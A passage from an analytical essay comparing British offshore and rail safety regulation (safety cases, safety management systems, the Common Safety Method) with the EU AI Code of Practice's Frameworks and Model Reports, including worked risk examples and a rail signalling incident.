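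A company whose safety case is refused can appeal to the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, but the refusal stands until the appeal is over. Operating an installation without an accepted case is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine.

### What acceptance means

HSE's guide for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, explains that accepting a safety case means that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case for health and safety. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The guide interprets "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", and tells inspectors to use professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. HSE wrote it for the previous regulations, but the current ones require the same main demonstrations.

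The guide gives four grounds for finding a demonstration deficient:

- The management system is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law.
- The audit arrangements are unlikely to achieve their purpose.
- The company identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions are likely to be invalid.
- Further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable.

The last ground means that a company can fail even if it describes its platform accurately and assesses every risk properly. For example, the company would have to build a better fire wall if the wall would be cheap compared with the protection it offered.

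HSE can accept a safety case despite a known breach of the law if the case includes a plan to correct the breach.

The assessors mostly take the company's facts on trust. HSE says it bases acceptance on the safety case and any clarifications or amendments made during the assessment, without verification. An intentionally misleading case is therefore a serious breach, because HSE would have accepted it on a false basis. Somebody has to test a fire pump to find out whether it works as well as the safety case assumes.

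### Independent verification

Regulation 9 requires the duty holder to set up a verification scheme for safety-critical equipment. Any part of the installation is safety-critical if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if its purpose is to prevent or limit one. This might include fire pumps, emergency valves and the legs of the platform, and the definition specifically includes computer programs.

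The scheme relies on a verifier, a competent person or organisation that must be independent enough of the company's management to remain objective. Verifiers cannot examine anything they are or have been responsible for.

The company writes a list of its safety-critical equipment and invites the verifier to comment. The verifier examines designs and work in progress, tests equipment where appropriate, and reports any needed repairs. The company must then take appropriate action and keep a record of it. It must also record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the scheme.

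For a production platform, all this starts before the design is complete, while changes are still relatively cheap. The scheme must continue for as long as the installation exists.

The company chooses the verifier, and the verifier reports to the company rather than to the regulator. According to HSE, the verifier has no legal duties under the regulations. The company has to make the scheme work, and inspectors can take action against the company if it has overlooked critical equipment, chosen an incompetent verifier or failed to put the scheme into effect.

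Some of the verifier's work reaches the regulator through the safety case. The company must consider the verifier's reports and reservations before it submits the safety case. It must also include a statement in the safety case that its list of critical equipment and its maintenance arrangements are or will be suitable.

The verifier does not have to decide whether the whole installation is safe enough or whether the company manages it well. Auditors assess the management system. They can be employees of the company, but they must be independent enough of the system to be objective. Regulation 27 requires the company to keep audit reports, and a record of what it did in response, for three years, both on the installation and at an address in Great Britain.

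### Keeping the safety case up to date

The duty holder must thoroughly review the safety case within five years of its first acceptance, and then at least every five years. The regulator can also order a review at any time. The duty holder sends the regulator a summary of a routine review within 28 days of finishing it, but the case does not need the regulator's acceptance again unless the review leads to a material change.

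HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which HSE accepted the original case. HSE published this guidance because some companies still found it hard to tell which changes were material.

The change can be purely operational. Guidance from OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, quotes HSE as including "operational management changes of sufficient significance". The company that decided to test its emergency valves less often might therefore need the regulator's acceptance, even though it had not altered the valves.

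Under regulation 25, the regulator can tell the duty holder to revise the safety case without waiting for the duty holder to propose a change. It must explain why and allow at least 28 days. If it finds the revisions unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. Regulation 26 also prohibits operation if the regulator notifies the duty holder that the measures in the safety case are insufficient to prevent or limit a major accident.

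Regulation 28 also requires the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements described in the accepted case if they may affect people's safety or the environment. A company that writes in its safety case that two engineers will approve every permit can commit an offence by letting one engineer approve a permit alone, even if no other law requires a second signature. A company might respond by promising as little as possible, but its case would then be less likely to show that the company's management system is adequate.

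The duty holder has a defence for departing from the procedure if following it would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and there was too little time to revise the case, as might happen in an emergency.

If one of the company's activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, regulation 29 requires the company to reduce the risk to ALARP, stopping the activity if necessary. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking these measures. This duty applies even if the accepted safety case did not foresee the problem.

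### Mobile rigs and bridging documents

A mobile drilling rig might work for one oil company in spring and another in autumn, at sites with different weather, water depths and rock. The owner does not have to write a new safety case each time.

The rig's safety case covers a range of conditions rather than a single site. Schedule 7 requires the owner to state the weather and other environmental limits beyond which the rig cannot operate safely, the properties the seabed must have, and the locations where the rig can be used safely. The owner must also identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, including those the owner has no immediate plans to carry out. To use the rig outside the limits in the accepted case, the owner would have to revise those limits.

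Under regulation 24, a well operation is never a material change to a safety case, so a rig can drill one well after another under the same accepted case. Moving a production platform to a new location, however, is always a material change to the platform's safety case.

The details of each well go in a separate notification. The well operator, often a different company from the rig's owner, must normally send it at least 21 days before work begins. The notification describes the well's path, the rock and fluids the drill may encounter, and the barriers that will stop oil or gas from escaping. For a mobile rig, it also gives the weather, water depth and seabed conditions at the site. It includes a report from an independent well examiner and explains how the well operator and the rig's owner will coordinate their management systems. The work cannot start if the regulator objects.

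In a combined operation, a rig works so closely with another installation that an accident on one could endanger people on the other. For instance, a rig might drill new wells beside a platform that is still producing gas. Each company has an accepted safety case for its own installation and a management system for its own staff, but the two systems may have different permit rules and alarms.

The companies deal with this through a bridging document, which explains how their management systems will work together during the operation. It might settle who can authorise welding on the rig while gas is flowing on the platform, and who would order an evacuation. Every company involved must approve it. The notification to the regulator has to refer to the bridging document and summarise the companies' joint review of the hazards.

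Before 2005, a combined operation needed its own safety case. Now each installation's case contains general information about the combined operations it may take part in, and the notification supplies the details.

A rig may extract oil for up to 90 days to test a well and still count as a non-production installation. If its owner converts it for longer production, the operator must revise the safety case to include everything required for a production platform. The operator must send the revised case to the regulator at least three months in advance, and the rig cannot start producing until the regulator has accepted it.

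## How rail regulation divides the work

A British train operator needs a safety management system (SMS) that the regulator has accepted, but it does not need a safety case to run trains. It justifies particular trains, signals or working practices when it introduces or changes them. The railways had a safety case regime closer to the offshore one until the government replaced it in 2006.

### From safety cases to safety certificates

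The first railway safety case regulations date from 1994, when the government was breaking up British Rail, the state-owned company that ran both the tracks and the trains. Many companies would share the network, and each had to write a safety case. HSE, which regulated railway safety at the time, accepted the safety case from Railtrack, the new owner of the tracks and signals. Railtrack then accepted the train operators' safety cases. New regulations in 2000, the year after the Ladbroke Grove crash, gave HSE the job of accepting them all.

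A railway safety case covered one company, unlike an offshore safety case, which covers one installation. An operator with 200 trains wrote a single safety case explaining how it controlled the risks of its whole operation. Much of this document described the operator's SMS, so the change in 2006 was smaller than it sounds. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* calls the new SMS requirement "similar" to the earlier safety case regime.

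The new law was *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, usually known as ROGS. One reason for it was the EU's 2004 Railway Safety Directive. The overview *ROGS*, from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates rail safety in Britain, says the directive aimed to create a common approach to safety and support a single European market for rail services. A freight company would find it hard to run trains through four countries if each required a different kind of safety document.

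The Department for Transport says the directive was also an opportunity to combine several sets of rules and make "significant deregulatory changes". One change ended the statutory approval of new railway works and equipment. Instead, companies had to have an independent, competent person check that they were introducing these safely. Main-line companies stopped using that procedure in 2013 and now follow an EU procedure called the Common Safety Method.

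Britain kept these arrangements after leaving the EU, with few changes of substance.

### What the management system has to contain

A railway company must document every part of its SMS. ROGS took their list of basic elements from the directive:

- a safety policy approved by the chief executive;
- safety targets, and plans for reaching them;
- procedures for meeting technical standards and for assessing the risks of changes;
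- training for staff, and ways of sharing safety information;
- procedures for reporting and investigating accidents and near misses;
- emergency plans;
- regular internal audits.

A company adapts its safety management system to its own operations, so a freight firm with three locomotives can have a much simpler one than a national passenger operator.

The SMS must control every category of risk, including risks from contractors and from the supply of maintenance and materials. But a train operator cannot control everything that might derail its trains, because another company inspects the rails. ROGS therefore allow companies to meet some requirements through their systems taken together. The infrastructure manager, which is responsible for the tracks and signals, must also coordinate its emergency procedures with those of the train operators and allow them to work in the way ORR has accepted.

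Offshore companies face a similar problem when a rig works beside a platform, and they write a bridging document for that operation. Railway companies share the same tracks every day, so cooperation has to be a permanent part of their management systems.

### How the regulator accepts it

A train operator applies to ORR for a safety certificate, and an infrastructure manager applies for a safety authorisation. ORR has four months to decide on a certificate and must give reasons for accepting or refusing the application. Nobody can lawfully run trains on the main line without a certificate, except on sections closed for engineering work.

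The certificate has two parts. In Part A, ORR accepts the operator's evidence that its SMS meets the requirements. In Part B, it accepts the evidence about how the operator will run safely on the particular network. Like HSE's acceptance of an offshore safety case, the certificate is a judgement about the company's evidence and does not mean that ORR has found each train to be safe.

A certificate lasts for up to five years and states the type and extent of the company's operations. A company that wants to change either substantially must have its certificate amended first. A passenger operator would probably have to do this before it started carrying freight.

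In 2016, 55 companies held certificates or authorisations for the main line, and 18 held them for other systems such as metros. Tramways and other systems that never exceed 40 km/h need a written safety management system but no certificate, unless they also use the main line.

Main-line companies must send ORR an annual safety report covering their progress towards safety targets, internal audit results and any deficiencies they have found. ORR also inspects companies between applications. It can order improvements, prohibit a dangerous practice or prosecute. It can also revoke a certificate, which would stop all the operations the certificate covers.

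Under a new Railway Safety Directive that the EU adopted in 2016, train operators now apply for a single safety certificate, which can cover several countries. The EU Agency for Railways issues it, although a company that operates in only one country can apply to the national authority instead. The certificate still depends on the company's SMS and lasts for up to five years. National authorities continue to give infrastructure managers their safety authorisations.

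### Changes that need their own assessment

ORR's acceptance of an SMS is a reason to think that a company has a sensible process for assessing new signals, but it does not show that a particular set of signals is safe. To assess that, main-line companies use the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment. The method is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which Britain has kept in a corrected form.

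The company that wants to make the change is the "proposer". A change can be technical, such as new trains, or operational, such as new rules for drivers. It can also be organisational, such as merging two maintenance departments. If the change has no effect on safety, the proposer records why and can go ahead. Otherwise, it must decide whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

- Failure consequence: what is the credible worst case if the system fails?
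- Novelty: is the change new to the industry, or to this company?
- Complexity: how complicated is it?
- Monitoring: could the company see a problem developing and intervene?
- Reversibility: could the company go back to the old system?
- Additionality: is the change significant in combination with other recent ones?

The regulation gives no thresholds or weights for these criteria. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023) suggests starting with additionality, because the proposer has to know how much change it is assessing. The proposer should include other safety-related changes since the last full assessment, and it may not split a large change into small ones to avoid the process. ORR then suggests weighing uncertainty, which comes from novelty and complexity, against the consequences of failure. The proposer can use monitoring and reversibility to decide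 borderline cases.

The proposer decides whether a change is significant and does not need anyone's approval. If it decides the change is not significant, it does not have to appoint an independent assessor, but it must still assess the risks under other laws. ORR may check how the proposer reached its decision. Main-line companies must also summarise these decisions in their annual safety reports, which might help ORR notice a company that rarely finds a change significant.

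For a significant change, the proposer defines the system it is changing, including the people who use it and the equipment it connects to. It then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and lists them in a hazard record, along with the measures that control each hazard and the organisation responsible. It can set aside negligible risks. ORR gives a paper cut and a meteorite impact as examples.

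### Three ways to accept a risk

The proposer has three ways to show that each remaining risk is acceptable, and can use different ones for different hazards.

The proposer can follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard. For instance, a recognised fire standard might cover the seats in a new carriage. If the standard is relevant to the hazard and the proposer follows it, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The proposer can also use standards from other industries, such as aviation, but it must justify them to the independent assessor.

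The second way is to compare the new system with a reference system, an existing one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. It must have similar functions, connections to other equipment, and operating and environmental conditions. Platform doors that have worked well in an underground station might be a poor reference for a station on a windy coast. Where the two systems differ, the proposer must show that the new one is at least as safe or add safety measures. The Code's safe reference models are based on a similar idea.

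ORR warns that a good service record is unlikely to be enough for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose the target is at most one dangerous failure in a billion operating hours. Even if the reference system has never failed, the proposer would need a record of *T* hours to be 95% confident that it meets the target, where

e^(−*T*/10⁹) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3 billion hours.

A thousand identical units running day and night would take about 340 years to build up that record. The proposer must therefore also show that the new system follows the same engineering principles and safety processes as the old one.

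The third way is explicit risk estimation, which companies often use for complex or innovative changes. The proposer estimates, in words or numbers, how often each hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be. In Britain, the proposer must generally reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which is equivalent to the ALARP standard.

The regulation provides fixed targets for proposers that make numerical estimates for electronic systems. A function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths should fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. The target is once in ten million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. A proposer that meets the target does not have to reduce the risk further, as long as it also controls design errors through suitable safety and quality processes. This condition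 matters for software because a programming mistake causes the same failure every time the same circumstances arise, unlike the random failure of a worn-out component.

### Who checks the assessment

The proposer of a significant change must appoint an independent assessment body. This can be an outside firm or another part of the same company, but it must have accreditation or official recognition. An in-house body shows its independence by having different managers, taking no part in designing the safety measures and being free from undue commercial pressure.

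The assessment body checks how the proposer carried out the process and whether the results are sound. It may do this by sampling. It cannot tell the proposer which of the three ways of accepting a risk to use, and it cannot question the decision about whether the change was significant.

If ORR has already issued the company a certificate or authorisation, the assessment body looks at how the company applied its general risk assessment procedures to this change and does not need to examine the procedures themselves. If it finds that the procedures are faulty, it should tell ORR as well as the company. An assessment of one signalling project can therefore reveal a weakness in the company-wide SMS.

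The assessment body presents its findings in a safety assessment report. The proposer can disagree with the report but must record why. The proposer then makes a written declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level and decides whether to go ahead. The assessment body does not approve the change.

Some new or upgraded trains and signalling systems also need ORR's authorisation before they enter service, so ORR examines some items as well as companies. But it has less freedom than HSE has offshore. ORR must accept the proposer's declaration, and cannot ask for additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, whereas HSE can find a safety case deficient because a further safety measure is reasonably practicable. If a change does not need authorisation, the railway company keeps the declaration in its records.

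### Safety cases for signalling

Signalling engineers still write safety cases, usually to the European standard EN 50129. The latest edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), came out in May 2026 and has more on cybersecurity and on the tools engineers use to develop signalling systems. The 2018 edition remains available until May 2029. The standard specifies what evidence a supplier should present, but lets the authorities decide how to approve a system.

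A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts:

1. The definition of the system identifies exactly what the safety case covers, including the version.
2. The quality management report explains how the supplier avoided mistakes in design and manufacture.
3. The safety management report describes how the supplier identified hazards, set safety requirements and checked that the system met them.
4. The technical safety report explains why the design is safe, including when components fail.
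5. A section on related safety cases lists any others that this one depends on.
6. The conclusion brings the argument together and states the conditions under which it holds.

The second and third parts are about management, but they cover the work on one system. The company's SMS covers everything it does.

The standard also has three levels of safety case, so that a supplier does not have to repeat work for every line. A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment, such as a computer that stops if its two processors produce different results, wherever a railway uses it. A generic application safety case covers a type of use, such as controlling level crossings. A specific application safety case covers one installation, with its own track layout and speed limits.

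An authority in one country can accept generic safety cases from another, but the standard does not aim for this with safety cases for specific applications. O'Sullivan explains in *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, written for the Irish rail regulator, that only a safety case for the specific application can support an authorisation in Ireland. To put a system into service, the applicant must also have prepared the safety case under an SMS that the regulator has accepted. The regulator evaluates these safety cases itself, as one part of its decision.

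### An example: new signalling on one line

Suppose Network Rail, which manages most of Britain's railway infrastructure, wants to replace the signals beside a rural line with a system that sends instructions to a screen in the driver's cab. ORR's guidance uses a change of this kind as an example of a significant one. The main claims might be divided as follows:

| Claim | Where the company makes it | Who examines it |
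|---|---|---|
| Network Rail can manage risks across its network, including those from changes | SMS and application for a safety authorisation | ORR |
| The train operator can train its drivers and maintain its trains | SMS and application for a safety certificate | ORR |
| The signalling computer stops safely if a component fails | Generic product safety case | Independent assessor |
| The computer is suitable for cab signalling | Generic application safety case | Independent assessor |
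| The system has the right track layout and speed limits for this line | Specific application safety case | Independent assessor |
| Network Rail has controlled all the identified hazards of the change | Hazard record and written declaration | Assessment body, and ORR if the system needs authorisation |

These claims depend on each other. The safety case for the computer might assume that signallers check a display after every restart. Network Rail would then have to write this check into its procedures and train signallers to do it.

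On the Cambrian lines in Wales, an assumption like this turned out to be wrong. The lines were a pilot for cab signalling in Britain, and the new system came fully into use in March 2011, before the current version of the Common Safety Method. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, a joint team from Network Rail and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, prepared the safety case. Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent assessor, and a panel of Network Rail's own experts decided whether the safety case was acceptable.

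On the night of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted without loading the temporary speed restrictions on the coastal part of the route. The next morning, a train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h to give people enough time to see trains coming. There was no accident, and the driver reported the problem.

Ansaldo had intended signallers to catch this kind of failure by checking their display, but the fault that lost the speed restrictions also made the display show them as loaded. RAIB found that the design documents had not clearly defined how to ensure the display received the right data, and neither Network Rail nor the assessor had noticed. The safety case also relied on documents from another project that was still in development. That project later changed its design in a way that happened to prevent the fault, but Network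 Rail and the assessor did not know this.

In the talk *Investigating Software Failures*, RAIB inspector Brown (2021) adds that the part of the system that handled the speed restrictions entered service without a generic product safety case or an equivalent. Brown also points out that independent assessors take samples and do not examine the design and programming in depth.

The signallers' display showed no sign of a fault, so better training would not have helped them prevent the incident. Someone had to find the fault in the equipment.

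### When companies and equipment come under review

Rail regulation in effect licenses a company continuously and examines equipment when it is new or when it changes. ORR supervises the company for as long as it operates, through annual reports, inspections and the renewal of its certificate. Once a new signalling system is in use, the company manages it through its SMS. The company adds the system's hazard record to the SMS and updates the record if it discovers a new hazard, gets new accident data or finds that an assumption has changed. The Common Safety Method has no equivalent of the offshore rule that duty holders must thoroughly review each safety case at least every five years.

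This leaves a possible gap when equipment stays the same but its surroundings change. If a new housing estate doubles the number of people using a level crossing, the crossing becomes more dangerous even though the railway has not changed anything. No proposer has to assess whether the change is significant, so the infrastructure manager has to notice the problem through its SMS. If it then decides to install barriers, that is a change to the railway, and it must consider whether the change needs a full assessment.

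A change to how the company is managed can also need this kind of assessment. ORR gives the example of a company that replaces an SMS built on many detailed standards with one that relies on trained staff and a few key principles. If the change is significant, the company has to identify the hazards and appoint an independent assessment body, as it would for a new signalling system.

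## The view that the two designs match

Offshore and rail companies have to show that they can manage danger in general, and also that a particular platform or change is safe. On this view, Signatories have to do the same two things, and the Code divides the work between the Framework and Model Reports in roughly the same way.

People who write about the Code tend to describe the Framework as a policy and the Model Report as the application of that policy. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during drafting, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Model Report "shows application of the Framework for each model". Papadatos likens the Framework to AI companies' existing safety policies, and the Model Report to a model card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and limits. CSET describes them similarly. Papadatos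 does not compare the Code with offshore or rail law, but the description would also suit a train operator, which has one set of procedures for assessing changes and applies them to each new project.

Safety cases are also becoming more familiar in AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says they "are becoming central to the governance of AI systems". A Model Report fits a safety case's usual pattern of claims, arguments and evidence fairly easily. The company might claim that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable, give the model's results on hacking tests as evidence, and argue that a model with these results is not capable enough to reach the tier in the Framework.

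Lee and colleagues mention an existing template for this kind of argument, in which a developer tries to show that a model cannot carry out harmful cyber tasks. They also list comparative arguments, in which a developer argues that a system is no worse than an existing one. The Code allows a similar argument using safe reference models. This makes it plausible that a Model Report is a kind of safety case, although the evidence is about AI research and not about what the Code's drafters intended.

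### The functions compared

The table shows where each function belongs in the three designs.

| Function | EU Code | Offshore | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Framework | SMS | SMS |
| Hazard identification | Method in the Framework, results in the Model Report | Method in the SMS, results in the safety case | Method in the SMS, results in the hazard record |
| Acceptance rule | Framework | Safety law | Common Safety Method and safety law |
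| Control of change | Framework and Model Report updates | SMS and revised safety case | SMS and assessment of each significant change |
| Audit | Framework assessment | Audit reports | SMS audits and annual safety report |
| Description of the item | Model Report | Safety case | System definition |
| Justification | Model Report | Safety case | Proposer's declaration and supporting evidence, such as a signalling safety case |
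| Limits of validity | Model Report | Safety case | Conditions in the signalling safety case |

In all three designs, the company writes a document about a particular item that describes the item, justifies it and states the limits of the justification. The company deals with responsibilities at the level of the whole company. Hazard identification and control of change involve both levels, because the company needs a general method and then has to apply it to each item.

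The rail rules make this link explicit. ORR explains that a company's SMS must apply the Common Safety Method, and that ORR checks this when it examines applications for certificates and authorisations. Under *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, a company's regular SMS audits must also cover its use of the method. The SMS therefore contains the procedure that each project follows, much as the Framework contains the procedure behind each Model Report.

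Model Reports and offshore safety cases differ less in scope than they seem to. A single Model Report can cover several models. An offshore safety case normally covers one installation, but *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* allow it to cover more than one production installation if the regulator approves this in writing.

The two designs match less well on audits. Offshore auditors must be independent enough of the management system to assess it objectively. Measure 1.3 of the Code does not say who should carry out the Framework assessment, although Commitment 8 expects an internal auditor or someone similar to advise the board. The acceptance rule is a more important exception, because a Signatory writes its own, unlike an offshore operator.

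### Following one hazard through each design

Suppose an operator is planning a gas platform, and an AI company is preparing to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The platform could leak gas that ignites, and criminals could use the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

Both companies start with rules that apply to everything they run. The schedules to *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator to design its management system to prevent any unplanned escape of hazardous substances, as far as reasonably practicable. It might have procedures for emptying a pipe before anyone opens it and for deciding who can restart a pump.

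The AI company must consider cyberattacks because they are one of the Code's four compulsory risks. The Code's definition includes models that make attacks much easier, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing software to exploit them. The company sets a tier for this risk in its Framework. METR's example tier is based on the reasoning that a model becomes much more dangerous when it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than the cost of hiring human experts.

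The operator then applies its rules to the platform. While it can still change the design, the operator must tell the regulator what alternatives it considered and how the chosen design deals with major hazards. In the safety case, it states how much gas each hazardous pipeline holds at the maximum allowable pressure. It also describes the equipment that contains the gas, prevents fires and protects people from toxic fumes.

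It must also assess how likely an accident is. For example, it might expect a serious leak once in 20 years, find that the emergency valve fails to close 2% of the time, and estimate a 10% chance that the escaping gas ignites:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 fires a year,

or one every 10,000 years. A second valve that failed independently of the first would reduce this to one every 500,000 years. The operator would have to consider whether adding it was reasonably practicable.

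The AI company can follow the same steps in its Model Report. It might describe a scenario in which a criminal group uses the model to attack hospitals. Its testers must be at least as good as that group at drawing out the model's hacking abilities. The company then estimates how likely the group is to get past its identity checks and filters, and how much harm would follow. If the model has reached the tier, the argument for releasing it may depend heavily on these protections, so the company must test them thoroughly, including against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

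Protections can be weaker than they seem. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who could make ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067.

A safeguard like this stops about 93% of individual attempts, but only half of the attackers who try ten times. The company would have to allow for this in its estimate and might close the accounts of people who keep trying.

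Offshore operators and AI developers both use several barriers. Offshore, the failure of one containment barrier must not be able to cause a major accident. Bengio and colleagues find that AI developers are adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring after release. The Code does not make this a fixed rule, but a company's safety margin must allow for the possibility that users get around its protections.

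Once the platform is operating and the model is on the market, both companies have to look for signs that they were wrong. The operator uses gas detectors, near-miss reports and valve tests. The AI company might search known malware and online forums for evidence that criminals are using its model. If it learns that the model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, it must normally report this to the AI Office within five days, or within two if critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption.

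An accident may reveal a problem at either level. If one faulty valve caused a leak, the operator can replace it and may need to revise that platform's safety case. If all its platforms test their valves too rarely, the operator must change its SMS. Similarly, a broken filter might affect only one Model Report, but a devastating attack using a model well below the cyber tier would suggest that the company had put the tier in the wrong place. The company would then have to correct the Framework and reconsider every model it had judged by that tier.

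### Relying on something similar

The Code and the rail rules both let a company rely on earlier work if a new model or system is similar enough to an existing one. In both, the comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model may be similar to its reference model for biological risks but not for cyberattacks.

The main difference is that a rail reference system must have been proven in use, whereas a new AI model can become a safe reference model as soon as it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. In Campos's example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together, the reference would be as new as the models that depended on it. If the company missed a danger in the large model, it might miss it in all three.

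The company also needs enough information about the reference model. The Code assumes that a company has this for its own models, and for any other model if the company has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. A company would therefore struggle to use a rival's closed model as a reference, even if its own model got the same test scores.

A railway company compares what the new system and the reference system do and the conditions they work in. The online notes *Use of reference system* explain that the reference system's safety measures then become requirements for the new system. A Signatory relies partly on benchmark scores. The benchmarks must cover general abilities as well as those relevant to the particular risk, and the Signatory must leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors.

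Small differences could add up over a series of models. If each model could be 2% more capable than its reference and then serve as the reference for the next, ten steps would allow an increase of

1.02¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 22%.

The Code seems to prevent this, because a model that qualified through similarity may have skipped parts of the full assessment that a reference model normally needs. The company would therefore have to keep comparing new models with the one it originally assessed in full.

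Rail law is stricter than the Code about checking the comparison. Both a Signatory and a railway company that uses a reference system for a significant change may skip some of the analysis, but an independent assessment body still checks the railway company's work. The Signatory may also skip the independent external evaluation.

Rail law also has a rule for reusing a system already assessed under the Common Safety Method. A new assessment body must not question the original safety assessment report if the conditions of use are the same and the company applied equivalent acceptance criteria. The Code's conditions for a reference model do not cover the criteria the company used to accept it, which could matter if the company has since tightened its Framework.

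The rail rules may soon change. The industry body responsible for RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* plans to review it in late 2026, after an updated regulation comes out.

### A description and a working system

The match is weaker if "safety management system" means the working system itself, because the Framework has to describe most of the company's processes and measures only at a high level.

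For example, a company could write in its Framework that it tests each model before giving it new tools, and that a senior executive can stop a release. The company still has to decide who runs the tests outside working hours, what happens if half of them crash, and whether the executive sees the results before the company announces the launch. Two companies with identical Frameworks could handle these questions very differently.

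Someone who thinks the two designs match can reply that the Framework is only part of the Code. Measure 1.2 requires the company to carry out the processes in its Framework. The company must also keep track of its processes and key decisions so that it can show the AI Office, on request, that it is following the chapter.

The Framework therefore best matches the document in which an offshore duty holder describes its management system. The system itself corresponds to what the AI company does to carry out the Framework and the rest of the chapter.

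With this correction, the two designs still largely match. However, the AI Office may learn less from a company's documents about how the company works than an offshore regulator would. A safety case must include any information from the management system that is relevant to the platform. A Model Report must describe the access and resources the company gave its testers, but it does not have to explain how the company's staff would respond to an incident involving that model.

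### Who writes the acceptance criteria

An offshore operator can choose its own methods and internal targets, but it has to show that its measures satisfy safety law, so the standard of acceptable risk comes from outside its own documents. Under the Code, a Signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk in its Framework and then uses them to judge its own models.

Suppose two AI companies use the same set of hacking challenges. At one company, a model reaches the cyber tier if it solves 50% of the challenges, and at the other, 70%. Each company then develops a model that solves 60%. Leaving safety margins aside, only the first company has to add the protections for that tier. The models are equally capable, and both companies have followed their own Frameworks.

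Two offshore operators with identical platforms could also disagree, for example about whether a stronger fire wall was reasonably practicable. But both would be applying the same legal standard, and the regulator could tell one that it had applied the standard wrongly.

The Code does limit a company's freedom, since the criteria must be appropriate, the company must justify them, and the Framework as a whole must be state of the art. The AI Office could use these requirements to challenge the company with the 70% tier, but it would have no external threshold to cite. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as the criteria Signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable".

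Papadatos argues in the AI Frontiers article that regulators should work towards explicit thresholds, as in other high-risk industries. In American aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The strictest rail target for electronic systems is the same. Papadatos accepts that such thresholds are still difficult to define for every AI risk, because AI risk management is at an early stage.

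The Framework can still serve as a management system document without an external threshold. But it also sets the standard that each model's justification must meet, whereas an offshore operator cannot set the equivalent standard in its SMS.

### Errors that pass into every Model Report

An offshore duty holder must show in each safety case that its management system is adequate. A Signatory must show in each Model Report that the model's risks are acceptable, and it does this by applying the criteria in its Framework. If those criteria are wrong, every Model Report can contain the same error.

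Suppose a company sets its cyber tier by what one copy of a model can do alone. It then releases three models that score well below the tier, and their Model Reports accurately describe the tests and explain the safety margin. But attackers can run hundreds of copies together to carry out attacks that a single copy could not. The mistake is in the Framework, so someone who only checked the Model Reports against the Framework would not find it.

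Offshore companies can make the same kind of mistake, because each company's safety cases all rely on one management system. But each safety case gives the regulator another chance to find the mistake, on a platform where its consequences may be easier to see.

The best reply is that the Code requires the company to defend its Framework too. Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the company must justify how using its criteria ensures that each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company in the example would have to explain why the abilities of one copy are a good guide to the danger from hundreds, and it might discover in trying to do so that they are not.

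The annual Framework assessment under Measure 1.3 gives the company another chance to find the mistake. The company must carry out the assessment early if, for instance, a near miss involving a similar model suggests that its own models may not be safe enough. An incident at one company could therefore lead another to correct its Framework.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody has to defend the criteria. It is less convincing as a way to close the gap with offshore law, because the company can justify its criteria in general terms without explaining why they suit each new model. If it released a model every three months and nothing alerted it to the problem, it could apply a faulty tier to about four models between annual assessments.

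How closely the two designs match may depend largely on how the AI Office interprets Measure 7.2, which requires "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". On a strict reading, the company would have to explain why its criteria work for this model, as well as say that the model met them. The Model Report would then be closer to an offshore safety case. However, Measure 4.1 requires the company to use its criteria to determine what is acceptable, so the company could argue that applying them correctly is sufficient justification.

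On that narrower reading, the Code looks more like rail regulation. An assessment body for a signalling project can also take the company's general procedures as given, but only because ORR has already accepted the company's SMS. A Signatory, however, can apply its criteria before anyone outside the company has approved them.

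## The view that a Model Report is a disclosure and not a safety case

A Signatory does not need anyone's approval for a Model Report either. Some critics therefore consider it a disclosure, in which a company tells the regulator what it found and did. A safety case, by contrast, has to persuade a reader who can reject it.

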